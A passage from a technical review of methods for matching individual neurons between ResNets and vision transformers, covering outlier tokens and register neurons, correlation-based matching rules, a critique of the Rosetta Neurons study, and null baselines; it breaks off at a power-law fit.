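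Raghu and colleagues emphasised how global transformers are, while Huang and colleagues emphasised how local they are. Part of the difference may come from the formula for receptive field size, which divides the total influence by the maximum. A receptive field with a tall central peak therefore counts as small, even if most of the influence comes from outside the peak. Suppose a token's own patch has an influence of 100 and each of the other 195 patches has an influence of 1. The total is 295, so the receptive field's size is equivalent to about three patches, yet 66% of the influence comes from outside the token's own patch. A neuron's map could then peak in the right place while its weaker values depended on the rest of the image.

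### Which layers resemble each other

Raghu and colleagues compared whole layers, which helps narrow down where in a transformer to look for a ResNet neuron's counterpart. The lower half of a ResNet matched a much smaller share of the transformer, and this also held for larger models. The lowest 100 layers of ResNet-152 were most similar to the lowest 30 of ViT-H/14, counting intermediate steps within blocks as layers. Low and high layers also resembled each other more in transformers than in ResNets, so a neuron's depth in a transformer may be a weaker guide to what it responds to.

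To test whether attention distance mattered, the researchers grouped the heads in a transformer's first block by how far away they typically attended. The most local heads had output most similar to the ResNet's early layers, and the similarity fell steadily as the distance grew. When trained only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not learn local attention in their lowest layers, though the smaller ViT-B/32, which has 32-pixel patches, did. A large transformer trained on too little data may therefore have few counterparts to a ResNet's early neurons.

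The transformer's last layers probably resemble the ResNet least because they mainly update the class token. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of each layer's addition with that of the vector already in the residual stream. In the first half of the network, layers made relatively large additions to the patch tokens and small ones to the class token. In the second half, the class token changed most. A neuron in a late block can therefore have a well-localised map and still barely change the patch tokens.

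### High-norm tokens

A small share of tokens describe their patches poorly. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the length, or norm, of each token's vector. In the largest version of DINOv2, Meta's successor to DINO, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They tended to occur on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

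The researchers trained simple linear models to find out what information the tokens held:

| Task | Ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the token's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Identify the type of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |

The outliers held less information about their own patches and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store and process global information. A neuron that responds to this information produces a bright spot on an uninformative patch, such as a patch of empty sky, even though the sky has nothing to do with the response.

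Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but they also found them in Base-size models from other families. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that small models can have them. In the Base version of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, outlier tokens had a pixel reconstruction error of 984, compared with 573 for ordinary tokens. DINO and the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 had no clear outliers.

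In Swin, which uses windowed attention and merges patches, high-norm tokens instead clustered on meaningful parts of the image and reconstructed their patches slightly better than ordinary tokens did. Discarding high-norm tokens could therefore remove real features from a comparison.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, reported that outlier tokens mainly carry texture and background. They used sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. However, they selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms in DINOv2-Small, which appears to have no true outliers, so they were probably studying ordinary tokens.

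### The neurons that create the outliers

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the outlier tokens to individual feed-forward neurons. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the largest token norm jumped after the feed-forward block in layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that block had consistently high values at the outlier tokens, and the maps shown in the paper matched the outlier positions almost perfectly. In DINOv2-L, the jump came at layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

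Jiang and colleagues called these register neurons and tested whether they cause the outliers. They selected the neurons with the highest average activation at outlier positions, including some from earlier layers. They copied each neuron's highest value to a patch of their choice and set its values everywhere else to zero. The outlier moved to that patch. Intervening on random neurons had little effect, even using the register neurons' high values.

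They also used the method on photographs of objects with misleading labels written across them. The labels originally fooled OpenAI's CLIP model 50.5% of the time. Moving outliers onto the text cut this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the text in the image itself. This is strong evidence that an outlier displaces the local content of its patch.

A register neuron's map shows where the network keeps global information, not where a visual feature is. The network still depends on these neurons, since setting them to zero reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. If two transformers place outliers on blank patches, their register neurons could match closely without sharing any visual feature. Darcet and colleagues found that outliers are more common near image borders, which would make such matches more likely.

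Checking only a network's final output can miss outliers that appear in earlier layers. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest norms in DINOv2-L fell again in the last layer. This may be why Baxevanakis and colleagues, who measured norms only at the output, saw a much cleaner map for that model.

### What one outlier does to a correlation

Consider two neurons that share nothing except one outlier. At each of 196 positions, both have independent random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At one position, both also have a value of 50 added. This shared value contributes

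50² × (1/196) × (195/196) ≈ 12.69

to their covariance. It contributes the same amount to each neuron's variance, on top of the 1 from the noise. The correlation is therefore about

12.69 / (12.69 + 1) ≈ 0.93

Without the shared value, the correlation would be close to 0. A shared value of 20 raises it to about 0.67, and a value of 10 to 0.34. Using more images helps only if the outlier is rare. Even if it occurs in only one image out of ten, a value of 50 produces a correlation of 0.56.

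Outliers can create false matches between two transformers, but they usually hide real matches between a transformer and a ResNet. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found high-norm tokens in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels but no equivalent in a ResNet. Suppose a ResNet channel and a transformer neuron agree exactly at 195 positions, again with a variance of 1. If the transformer neuron has a value of 50 at the last position, while the channel is at its average, their correlation is only 0.27.

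Only some neurons are likely to have such extreme values. Layer normalisation rescales every token before the feed-forward layer, so a token with a large norm does not necessarily produce large activations. In layer 6 of OpenCLIP, most neurons were close to zero at the outlier tokens. But a search that ranks millions of pairs by correlation will rank the few affected pairs near the top.

### Remedies and their costs

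The simplest remedies change how the researcher scores the maps. Clipping replaces every value above a limit with the limit itself. Rank correlation replaces each value with its place in the order from lowest to highest, then correlates the places. The following table applies both to the two examples above and to a third, in which two neurons have a value of 10 at the same five positions and tiny, unrelated values elsewhere:

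| Score | Unrelated neurons with a shared outlier | Matching neurons, outlier in one | Matching neurons active at five positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Pearson after clipping at 3 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Rank correlation | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Rank correlation handles the outliers well but almost completely misses the third match, because the five active positions supply only five of the 196 ranks and the order of the tiny values determines the rest. This is a serious drawback for transformer neurons, because GELU leaves small differences between inactive positions, whereas ReLU would set them all to zero.

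Clipping works in all three cases, but only because the limit suits the examples. A common rule sets the limit at three standard deviations above a neuron's average. The outlier inflates the standard deviation, so this rule would put the limit at about 11 and leave the false match with a correlation of 0.40. Setting the limit at the neuron's 99th percentile avoids this, but it would remove nearly all the activity of a neuron active at fewer than 1% of positions.

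A researcher can also identify outlier tokens by their norm and drop those positions from both networks' maps. This keeps strong responses elsewhere, and in DINOv2 it would remove only about 2% of positions. The cutoff must be chosen for each model. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for the largest DINOv2, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. Computing the correlation with and without these positions shows how much a match depends on them.

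Register tokens deal with the outliers inside the network. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with them, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, and the four they normally used added less than 2% to the computation. Adding registers to DINOv2 also improved a method that uses its features to find objects without labels, from 35.3% to 55.4% correct on a standard set of photographs. The transformer design in *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers by default. Adding registers to an existing model, however, means training it again, and the new model's neurons are not the ones the researcher set out to study.

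Jiang and colleagues avoided retraining by adding an extra token to a trained model and moving the register neurons' high values to it. OpenCLIP's accuracy stayed at 71.3%, and object discovery with DINOv2-L rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. The method keeps the original weights, but researchers first have to find the register neurons in each model. It also changes what later layers receive, so their neurons may not behave exactly as before. Jiang and colleagues tested it mainly on OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

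Cleaner patch tokens may also matter less to the network's output. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, blocked the final class token's access to either the patches or the registers in DINOv2 models trained with registers. The patches alone reproduced the usual output almost perfectly in the Small and Base versions, but not in the Large and Giant versions. In the Giant version, the registers alone came closer than the patches alone. A neuron's map in a large model may therefore show a feature's location correctly even if the patches there contribute little to the output.

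### Object information in background patches

Removing high-norm tokens does not return all information to the patch it came from. Shi and colleagues measured how similar each final patch token was to the class token (or, for ResNets, to the average over all positions), then checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 68.4% of images for a ResNet, 42.7% for a vision transformer and 41.5% for a vision transformer with registers. DINO's vision transformer has no high-norm tokens, but it scored only 45.3%, against 71.1% for a ResNet trained by the same method.

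Shi and colleagues argue that training on whole-image labels does little to keep information about an object on the object's own patches, and that attention lets this information spread into the background. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small, the score rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the long-range exchange of information also helped classification.

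The comparison with ResNets may exaggerate the gap. A ResNet directly averages the patches being scored, and the patches with the strongest responses contribute most to that average, whereas a class token has its own vector. The window experiment avoids this problem because it compares transformers with one another, and it still supports the idea that attention spreads object information.

This is compatible with Raghu and colleagues' finding that tokens resemble their own patches. The token for a patch of grass can keep information about the grass's colour and texture while also carrying information about a dog nearby. Neurons that respond to simple textures may therefore have more reliable maps than neurons that respond to whole objects. A transformer neuron that responds to dogs could be active on the surrounding grass and correlate poorly with a ResNet channel active only on the dog.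 To check a neuron, a researcher can move the dog to another part of the image and see whether the peak of the map moves with it.

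## Matching neurons by correlating their activation maps

Correlating all of ResNet-50's channels with all of ViT-B/16's neurons produces hundreds of millions of scores, and researchers need a rule for deciding which pairs count as matches. The choice of rule strongly affects how many neurons seem to have counterparts. Researchers first tried such rules on pairs of convolutional networks, where the maps have the same shape and the networks differ only in their training runs.

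### Two networks of the same design

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four followed the design of AlexNet, an early convolutional network with five convolutional layers, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They ran all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set through the networks and correlated the activations of pairs of channels over all images and positions. They compared each channel only with channels in the same layer of another network.

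The researchers used correlation because similar channels often differed greatly in scale. In the second layer, one network had a channel for horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8, while similar channels in two of the other networks averaged about 27. Correlation can miss nonlinear relations, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's value reduces uncertainty about another's, whatever the form of the relation. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

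Li and colleagues chose partners in two ways. A many-to-one rule gives each neuron in network A its best partner in network B, even if another neuron has already taken it. A one-to-one rule lets each neuron in B serve only once and looks for the assignment with the highest total correlation. For example, suppose each network has three neurons, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
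| A1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The many-to-one rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2. The one-to-one rule pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total correlation of 1.55. A2's correlation with its partner therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.40, even though B1 responds to nearly the same thing as A2. Li and colleagues suggested that this happens in real networks when, say, one network uses six neurons for human faces and the other uses five, which leaves the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner.

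For most channels in the first layer, the two rules chose the same partner. Their correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Deeper layers matched less well:

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Channels with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% |
| Second | 256 | 37% |
| Third | 384 | 63% |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% |

These networks had the same architecture, training images and task, yet most channels in the last three layers lacked a close counterpart. If a ResNet channel has no close counterpart in a vision transformer, the difference in architecture may therefore not be the reason, since a second ResNet might lack one too. The percentages of unmatched channels probably somewhat overstate what one network has and the other lacks, because a channel whose counterpart is one layer higher counts as unmatched. AlexNet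 is also much smaller and less accurate than the networks in current use.

Some of the unmatched channels corresponded to small groups of channels in the other network. Li and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, the model used an average of 2.5 channels per prediction, and its error was only about 5% higher than without the penalty. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 channels gave a good balance between accuracy and sparsity. From the third layer on, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why. They also clustered channels by correlation and found, for instance, four channels in one network and three in the other that all responded to green objects.

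### Mutual nearest neighbours

A one-to-one rule gives weak matches to neurons that have no real partner, and a many-to-one rule gives every neuron in network A a partner, even if the match is weak. A stricter rule keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, which are pairs in which each neuron is among the other's k best matches.

In the example above with k = 1, only the pair A1 and B1 qualifies. A2's best match is also B1, but B1's best match is A1. A3's best match is B2, but B2's best match is A2. With k = 2, five pairs qualify: A1 with B1, A2 with B1 and B2, and A3 with B2 and B3. Raising k recovers the strong link between A2 and B1, but it also adds the pair A3 and B3, whose correlation is only 0.25.

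The rule uses only rank, so it sets no minimum correlation. A neuron always has k best matches, however poor they are. The pair with the highest score is always mutual, because neither neuron can have a better partner. The search therefore finds at least one pair even between two untrained networks, so a count of mutual nearest neighbours needs a null baseline.

*Rosetta Neurons* calls these pairs "best buddies", a term from earlier work on finding a small image region inside a larger picture. That work showed that two points are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours when they come from the same distribution. This gives some reason to expect the rule to discard noise, but it does not establish how strong a correlation must be for two neurons to represent the same feature.

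### How *Rosetta Neurons* matched eight networks

*Rosetta Neurons* is the main study to place individual neurons from ResNets and vision transformers in the same set of matches. It used five networks that recognise images and three that generate them:

| Network | Design | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | ImageNet with labels |
| DINO-ResNet50 | Convolutional | ImageNet without labels |
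| CLIP-ResNet50 | Convolutional | Web images with captions |
| DINO-ViT, Base size | Transformer | ImageNet without labels |
| MAE, Base size | Transformer | ImageNet, filling in hidden patches |
| BigGAN | Generator | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN-XL | Generator | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | Generator | Photographs of cats or of horses |

The generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. These three mainly use convolutions, so their channels have activation maps too.

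The procedure matches one generator at a time with the recognition networks:

1. Draw 1,600 random latent codes, generate an image from each, and record the generator's activation maps.
2. Run the same images through a recognition network and record its maps.
3. Bring each pair of maps to a common grid by interpolation, and correlate them over all images and positions.
4. Keep the pairs that are mutual nearest neighbours with k = 5.
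5. Repeat this for the other recognition networks. If one generator neuron has a partner in every network, join those partners into a single match.
6. Match the generator with itself, and group matches whose generator neurons are mutual nearest neighbours of each other.

Each group from the last step counts as one concept. The search typically produced around 50 concepts.

Grouping is necessary because the number of joined matches can be misleading. With k = 5, a generator neuron can have up to five partners in each recognition network, so choosing one partner from each of five networks gives up to 5⁵ = 3,125 joined matches for that one neuron. The researchers also expected networks to contain several neurons for the same feature, which they called synonyms, and grouping puts these together.

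The procedure uses no human labels. People identified the concepts afterwards by looking at the maps, and many of the concepts are not objects. The researchers built separate concept dictionaries for individual ImageNet categories. The dictionary for the tench, a freshwater fish, included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone.

An illustration in *Rosetta Neurons* labels the matched neurons for four concepts by layer and number. Several of the transformer neurons have numbers such as 2,099 and 2,949. The residual stream of a Base-size transformer has only 768 coordinates, so these neurons must come from a wider layer. The numbers are consistent with the feed-forward layer, which has 3,072 hidden neurons.

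The layer numbers also show why it helps to search the whole network. The matches for the colour red in DINO-ViT and MAE are in layers 0 and 1, at the very start of the network, while the transformer matches for the other three concepts are in layers 6 to 11. Eleven of the twelve ResNet neurons come from a layer numbered 2. The neuron numbers go up to 992, so if the layers are numbered from zero, this is probably the third stage, which has 1,024 channels. A search like that of Li and colleagues, which paired only layers at the same depth, would have missed some of these matches. Four concepts chosen for an illustration are too few to show where counterparts usually lie.

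### The printed formula

The standard formula for the Pearson correlation divides the sum over positions by N, the total number of positions across all images. *Rosetta Neurons* omits this factor of 1/N from its printed formula. With 1,600 images on a 14 × 14 grid, the printed formula would give about 313,600 times the correlation.

This would not change the ranking of pairs on the same grid. But a 56 × 56 grid has sixteen times as many positions as a 14 × 14 grid, so the formula, taken literally, would score a pair on the larger grid about sixteen times as high as an equally correlated pair on the smaller one. The paper also calls the score a distance and defines the nearest neighbours as those with the smallest values, which would select the neurons with the most negative correlations.

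The matched maps in the paper's illustrations are active in the same places, and the text defines Rosetta Neurons as positively correlated, so both problems look like mistakes in the write-up rather than in the computation. Anyone repeating the work should include the factor and keep the highest correlations, as Dravid and colleagues do in their later version of the formula.

### Reconstructing and editing images

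*Rosetta Neurons* tested its matches by using them in GAN inversion, which means finding a latent code that makes a GAN reproduce a given photograph. The usual method starts with some code and adjusts it step by step to reduce the difference between the generated image and the photograph. The researchers also ran the photograph through a recognition network and rewarded codes that gave the GAN's matched neurons activation maps similar to those of their partners in the recognition network.

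They tried this on StyleGAN-XL with 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, five from each category. They compared the reconstructions with the originals using three measures. PSNR is based on the error in pixel values, and SSIM on local patterns of light and dark; higher is better for both. LPIPS compares the images using the features of a trained network, and lower is better.

| Matches used as guidance | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
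|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| DINO-ResNet50 | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| All five recognition networks | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

The rise in PSNR from 13.99 to 15.42 corresponds to a drop of about 28% in squared pixel error, so the matches clearly carry information about where things are in the photograph. However, CLIP-ResNet50 alone achieves 85% of the gain in PSNR, and only the last row, which uses all five networks, includes any transformers. That row has a worse LPIPS than either ResNet alone. It also adds the label-trained ResNet-50, so its small further gain in PSNR may not come from the transformers.

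The table does not include results for guidance from randomly paired neurons. The researchers suspected that the matches helped by constraining the layout of the image in the generator's early layers. Any set of maps that roughly marked the position of the main object might also constrain the layout to some extent, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from shared features.

In a more impressive test, the researchers guided a StyleGAN2 trained only on cats with the activation maps that photographs of dogs produced in a recognition network. The generated cats had the same poses as the dogs. The researchers had found the matches on generated cats, so the neurons for ears, noses and contours must have responded to the same features in dogs well enough to place them correctly. The method also worked with sketches and cartoons.

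The researchers also edited images by changing the maps of a generator's matched neurons and then searching for a latent code that would produce the altered maps. Shifting the maps moved the object, and enlarging them zoomed in. Setting one or two neurons to their lowest values removed the beer from a glass and the food from a plate. Raising a neuron's values added a tongue to a dog.

All of these tests act through the generator. An edit changes nothing inside a ResNet or a vision transformer, so it cannot show what the matched neuron does there. Even in the generator, an edit may not isolate the matched neuron's effect. Changing neurons directly caused visible flaws in large GANs, so the researchers searched for a new latent code instead. The new code can also alter any number of other neurons, and one of those may be what removes the beer.

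Most of the examples also involve only convolutional recognition networks. The network named in an edit's caption, if any, is usually DINO-ResNet50 or CLIP-ResNet50. The exception is an edit of a high-resolution photograph, which used matches between DINO-ViT and StyleGAN3, a GAN trained on faces.

### From two matches to a third

*Rosetta Neurons* matched each recognition network with a generator and never matched a ResNet directly with a transformer. A ResNet neuron and a transformer neuron that both correlate with the same generator neuron may not match each other.

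To see why, rescale each neuron's values to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let r₁ be the correlation between A and G, and r₂ the correlation between B and G. Each recognition neuron can then be split into a part that follows G and a remainder that is uncorrelated with G:

A = r₁G + e_A

B = r₂G + e_B

The remainders have variances of 1 − r₁² and 1 − r₂². Multiplying the two equations and averaging over all positions gives

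r_AB = r₁r₂ + cov(e_A, e_B)

The covariance of two quantities can never be larger in size than the product of their standard deviations, a fact known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

r_AB ≥ r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The blog post *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* derives the limit this way and gives an example with two correlations of 0.6. Their product is 0.36 and the square root term is 0.64, so A and B could have a correlation as low as −0.28. The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* derives the same limit geometrically. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. If A and B lie on opposite sides of G, the angle between them is about 106 degrees, whose cosine is −0.28.

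When both correlations with the generator equal r, the limit simplifies to 2r² − 1:

| Correlation of A and B with G | Lowest possible correlation between A and B | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

If neurons A and B correlate positively with a third neuron, at r₁ and r₂, they are guaranteed to correlate positively with each other only if r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, each must be above about 0.71, and guaranteeing a correlation of at least 0.5 between A and B requires each to be at least about 0.87. *Rosetta Neurons* does not report the correlations of its matched pairs, so readers cannot work out what those correlations guarantee.

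The worst case can arise with ordinary features. Suppose a generator neuron is active on a dog's whole face, which covers 20% of the positions in a set of images. A ResNet neuron is active on the ears, which make up half of the face, and a transformer neuron is active on the muzzle, which makes up the other half. Each has a correlation of 0.67 with the generator neuron, but the correlation between them is −0.11, the lowest value the formula allows. Neurons in a generator's early layers are likely to cover such broad areas because their maps may have only 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 positions.

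Using five recognition networks helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the ResNet neurons correlate positively with the transformer neurons. If all five neurons have a correlation of 0.6 with the same generator neuron, the average correlation over their ten pairs must be at least 0.20. But only six of those pairs join a ResNet to a transformer, and all six could have a correlation of −0.28 if the three ResNet neurons were perfectly correlated with one another and the two transformer neurons were too.

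These figures are limits, and the typical case should be better. *Sensitivity Analysis for Inference with Partially Identifiable Covariance Matrices* (2013) discusses the same structure for variables that have not been measured together. Without other information, the usual estimate of the missing correlation is the product r₁r₂, which assumes that the remainders e_A and e_B are uncorrelated. Two correlations of 0.8 then suggest a correlation of 0.64 between A and B. The remainders could also be positively correlated, which would make the correlation between A and B higher, since both recognition networks process the finished image and the generator does not. The illustrations in *Rosetta Neurons* support this possibility, because the ResNet and transformer maps look alike in the chosen examples.

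The formula also assumes that all three correlations use the same positions. For example, a 4 × 4 generator map is compared with a 7 × 7 ResNet map on a 7 × 7 grid, but with a 14 × 14 transformer map on a 14 × 14 grid. The two correlations then use differently smoothed versions of the generator's map, so the limit holds only approximately.

In many fields, two variables can't be correlated directly because they were measured in separate studies. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out which pairs of correlations guarantee a given third one, so that such variables can still be related. A ResNet and a vision transformer can both process the same image, so the activation maps of their neurons can be correlated directly. A generator is useful for visualising the concept two neurons share, but it isn't needed to check whether they match.

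### The missing tongue

A high correlation can also come from two features that usually occur together. For example, in the *Rosetta Neurons* dictionary for the briard, a long-haired sheepdog, a neuron in StyleGAN-XL and its match in DINO-ResNet50 appeared to represent the dog's tongue. In one image the tongue was not visible, but both neurons were active where it would normally be.

The two neurons' activation maps still matched on this image, so the error lies in calling the shared feature a tongue. The neurons may respond to the area below the nose, or to surroundings in which a tongue is likely. The same ambiguity can produce a false match between neurons that respond to different things. Suppose one neuron is active at the position of the mouth in every image, another is active there only if the tongue is visible, and neither is active at the other 195 positions. Their correlation is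 0.95 if nine in ten images show a tongue but 0.71 if only half do, so it depends on the choice of images as well as on the neurons.

Comparing activation maps by position separates neurons that respond to a dog's head from those that respond to its tail, because the two parts appear in different places in the same images. A tongue and a mouth appear in the same place, so separating their neurons requires images that contain one without the other.

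### Direct matches between ResNets and transformers

*Rosetta Neurons* supports the claim that some generator neurons have partners in both ResNets and transformers. It cannot show how reliably a given ResNet neuron has a counterpart in a transformer, because it gives no count of matches for each pair of architectures and no null baseline. The paper is often read as showing something stronger, that the same neurons recur whatever the architecture. For example, a survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), describes Rosetta neurons as reliably emerging across architectures, training methods and tasks.

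The figure of about 50 concepts can't replace such a count. It leaves out any feature that ResNets and transformers share but the generator lacks, and any feature missing from even one of the five recognition networks, so it could be far too low an estimate of what a ResNet and a transformer have in common. It could also include cases like the dog's face, where the ResNet neuron and the transformer neuron each match the generator but not each other.

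Later work has not filled this gap. Dravid and colleagues used the stricter k = 1 and succeeded with diffusion models, where the earlier method had failed, but all their networks were transformers. To find neurons common to more than two families of models, they took the neurons of one shared model and kept those with a match in each of the others. This again links the other models only through the shared one, so the same limit on the third correlation applies. No published study seems to have directly correlated the maps of individual ResNet and vision transformer neurons and reported how many match.

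Such a study could rely mostly on existing methods. A researcher could run a set of photographs through ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, arrange the transformer's patch values into maps, drop the outlier tokens and find the mutual nearest neighbours. Reporting the correlation of each match, separately for each ResNet stage, would distinguish close matches from pairs that are only the best of poor candidates. The results of Li and colleagues suggest running the same search on two ResNets trained from different starting weights, as a baseline. Finding close matches in the transformer for 40% of one ResNet's channels would suggest a large difference between architectures if 90% had close matches in the second ResNet, but almost no difference if only 45% did.

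## Chance matches, choice of images and model size

Finding that 40% of a ResNet's channels have a match in a vision transformer would mean little without a null baseline, the number of matches the same search finds between networks with nothing in common. *Rosetta Neurons* reported no null baseline. Dravid and colleagues reported two in their 2026 study of how the number of matches grows with model size. All the vision models in that study are transformers, so its counts cannot show how many neurons a ResNet and a vision transformer share. Its controls would also work for that comparison, but they leave one explanation untested.

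### Why a search always finds a match

Suppose a ResNet channel has nothing in common with any of ViT-B/16's 36,864 neurons. Its correlations with them will scatter around zero, and the search will keep the highest. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, worked out how far this can raise a score when researchers look for the best-matching pair of layers in two networks. If chance scores have an average of μ and a spread of σ, the expected highest of M scores is at most

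μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The same reasoning applies to neurons. The following figures assume independent comparisons and activations that follow a bell curve:

| Independent measurements per neuron | Typical chance correlation | Expected best of 36,864 | Expected best of 557 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
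| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Rarely active neurons can exceed these values because a few positions determine their correlations. Still, 50,000 images give almost ten million positions on a 14 × 14 grid, so accidental correlations should be tiny even if neighbouring positions are largely redundant.

Using more images does not remove chance matches from a count of mutual nearest neighbours, because the rule uses only the ranks of the scores. With k = 1, a pair qualifies if its score is the highest in both its row and its column of the correlation table. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a row and a column together hold 15,104 + 36,864 − 1 = 51,967 scores. If the networks shared no features and all the scores were independent random numbers, each pair would have a 1 in 51,967 chance of qualifying. Across 557 million pairs, that gives about 10,700 matches, so about 71% of the ResNet's channels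 would have a match.

### What a null baseline must preserve

Real networks produce far fewer chance matches than independent scores would. Dravid and colleagues recorded two models' activations on the same images, then shuffled one model's activations so that each value from the other model was paired with a value from a random patch of a random image. They repeated the matching with k = 1 and found about 20 to 100 pairs. Their smallest models have around 40,000 neurons, for which independent scores would give about 20,000 pairs.

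The likely reason is that neurons within a network resemble one another. If ten neurons respond almost identically, they will tend to have the same best match in the other network, but only one of them can be that neuron's best match in return. A few very sparse neurons may also be the best match for many others, since their chance correlations can be unusually high.

A null baseline therefore has to break the link between the two networks while preserving these relations within each network and each neuron's own distribution of values. Shuffling the positions in the same order for every neuron of one model does this. Shuffling each neuron separately would destroy the resemblances within the model and could raise the number of chance matches into the thousands, making a real count look less impressive than it is.

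The baseline must also repeat the whole search. Gröger and colleagues stress this for layers: if a study reports the best of many scores, it should compare that score with the best of many shuffled scores. Comparing it with a typical shuffled score would make almost any winner look significant. They calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

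Dravid and colleagues used three shuffles at each model size, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. Three shuffles are enough to show a large drop in the total, but too few to test a single neuron's best match in this way.

After applying the correction, Gröger and colleagues found that much of the reported convergence between large networks disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but agreement about which images are close neighbours remained. Their results concern whole representations, but a search over single neurons makes many more comparisons than a search over layers.

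#### Untrained networks

Shuffling shows whether matches depend on both networks processing the same images, but not whether they depend on training. An untrained network's random weights may still produce maps that follow brightness or strong edges in the image.

Dravid and colleagues ran their search on untrained transformers with three sets of random starting weights. They found few matches and no consistent increase with model size. This is good evidence that training produces most of the matches in their study, but this may not hold for other architectures or measures. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found some similarity between two untrained networks and attributed it to their weights coming from the same random distribution.

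*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also found that untrained networks shared dimensions with one another far above chance, though it compared dimensions of representations rather than single neurons. The untrained networks' shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgements with 35.2% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for trained models and 33.3% for guessing, so they had little to do with how people compare objects.

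Fresh random weights also differ from trained ones in size and distribution. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained ResNet-18. This scrambles what the filters detect but keeps the weights' values, so their size and distribution stay closer to the original.

#### Rotated neurons

A neuron can also have a real match without being special. If two networks represent many of the same features, even a random mixture of one network's neurons may correlate fairly well with a neuron in the other.

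*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) tested this by comparing each neuron's best match with its best match in a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer, where every coordinate is a mixture of neurons. In one language model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had a real match that exceeded the rotated one by more than 0.5, a cutoff the paper acknowledges is arbitrary. The same test on vision models would show how much of a match depends on the neuron itself, but Dravid and colleagues did not report one.

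### Matches in larger models

For their vision experiments, Dravid and colleagues paired models that generate images with models that recognise them. The generators were diffusion models that turn random noise into a picture in one step. The recognition models came from three families. OpenCLIP was trained on images with captions, DINOv2 on images without labels, and Pixio by filling in hidden parts of images. The models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons.

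For each pair, the generator produced 50,000 images, spread evenly over the thousand ImageNet categories, and the recognition model processed the same images. The researchers kept mutual nearest neighbours with k = 1 and fitted the counts to a power law:

number of matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

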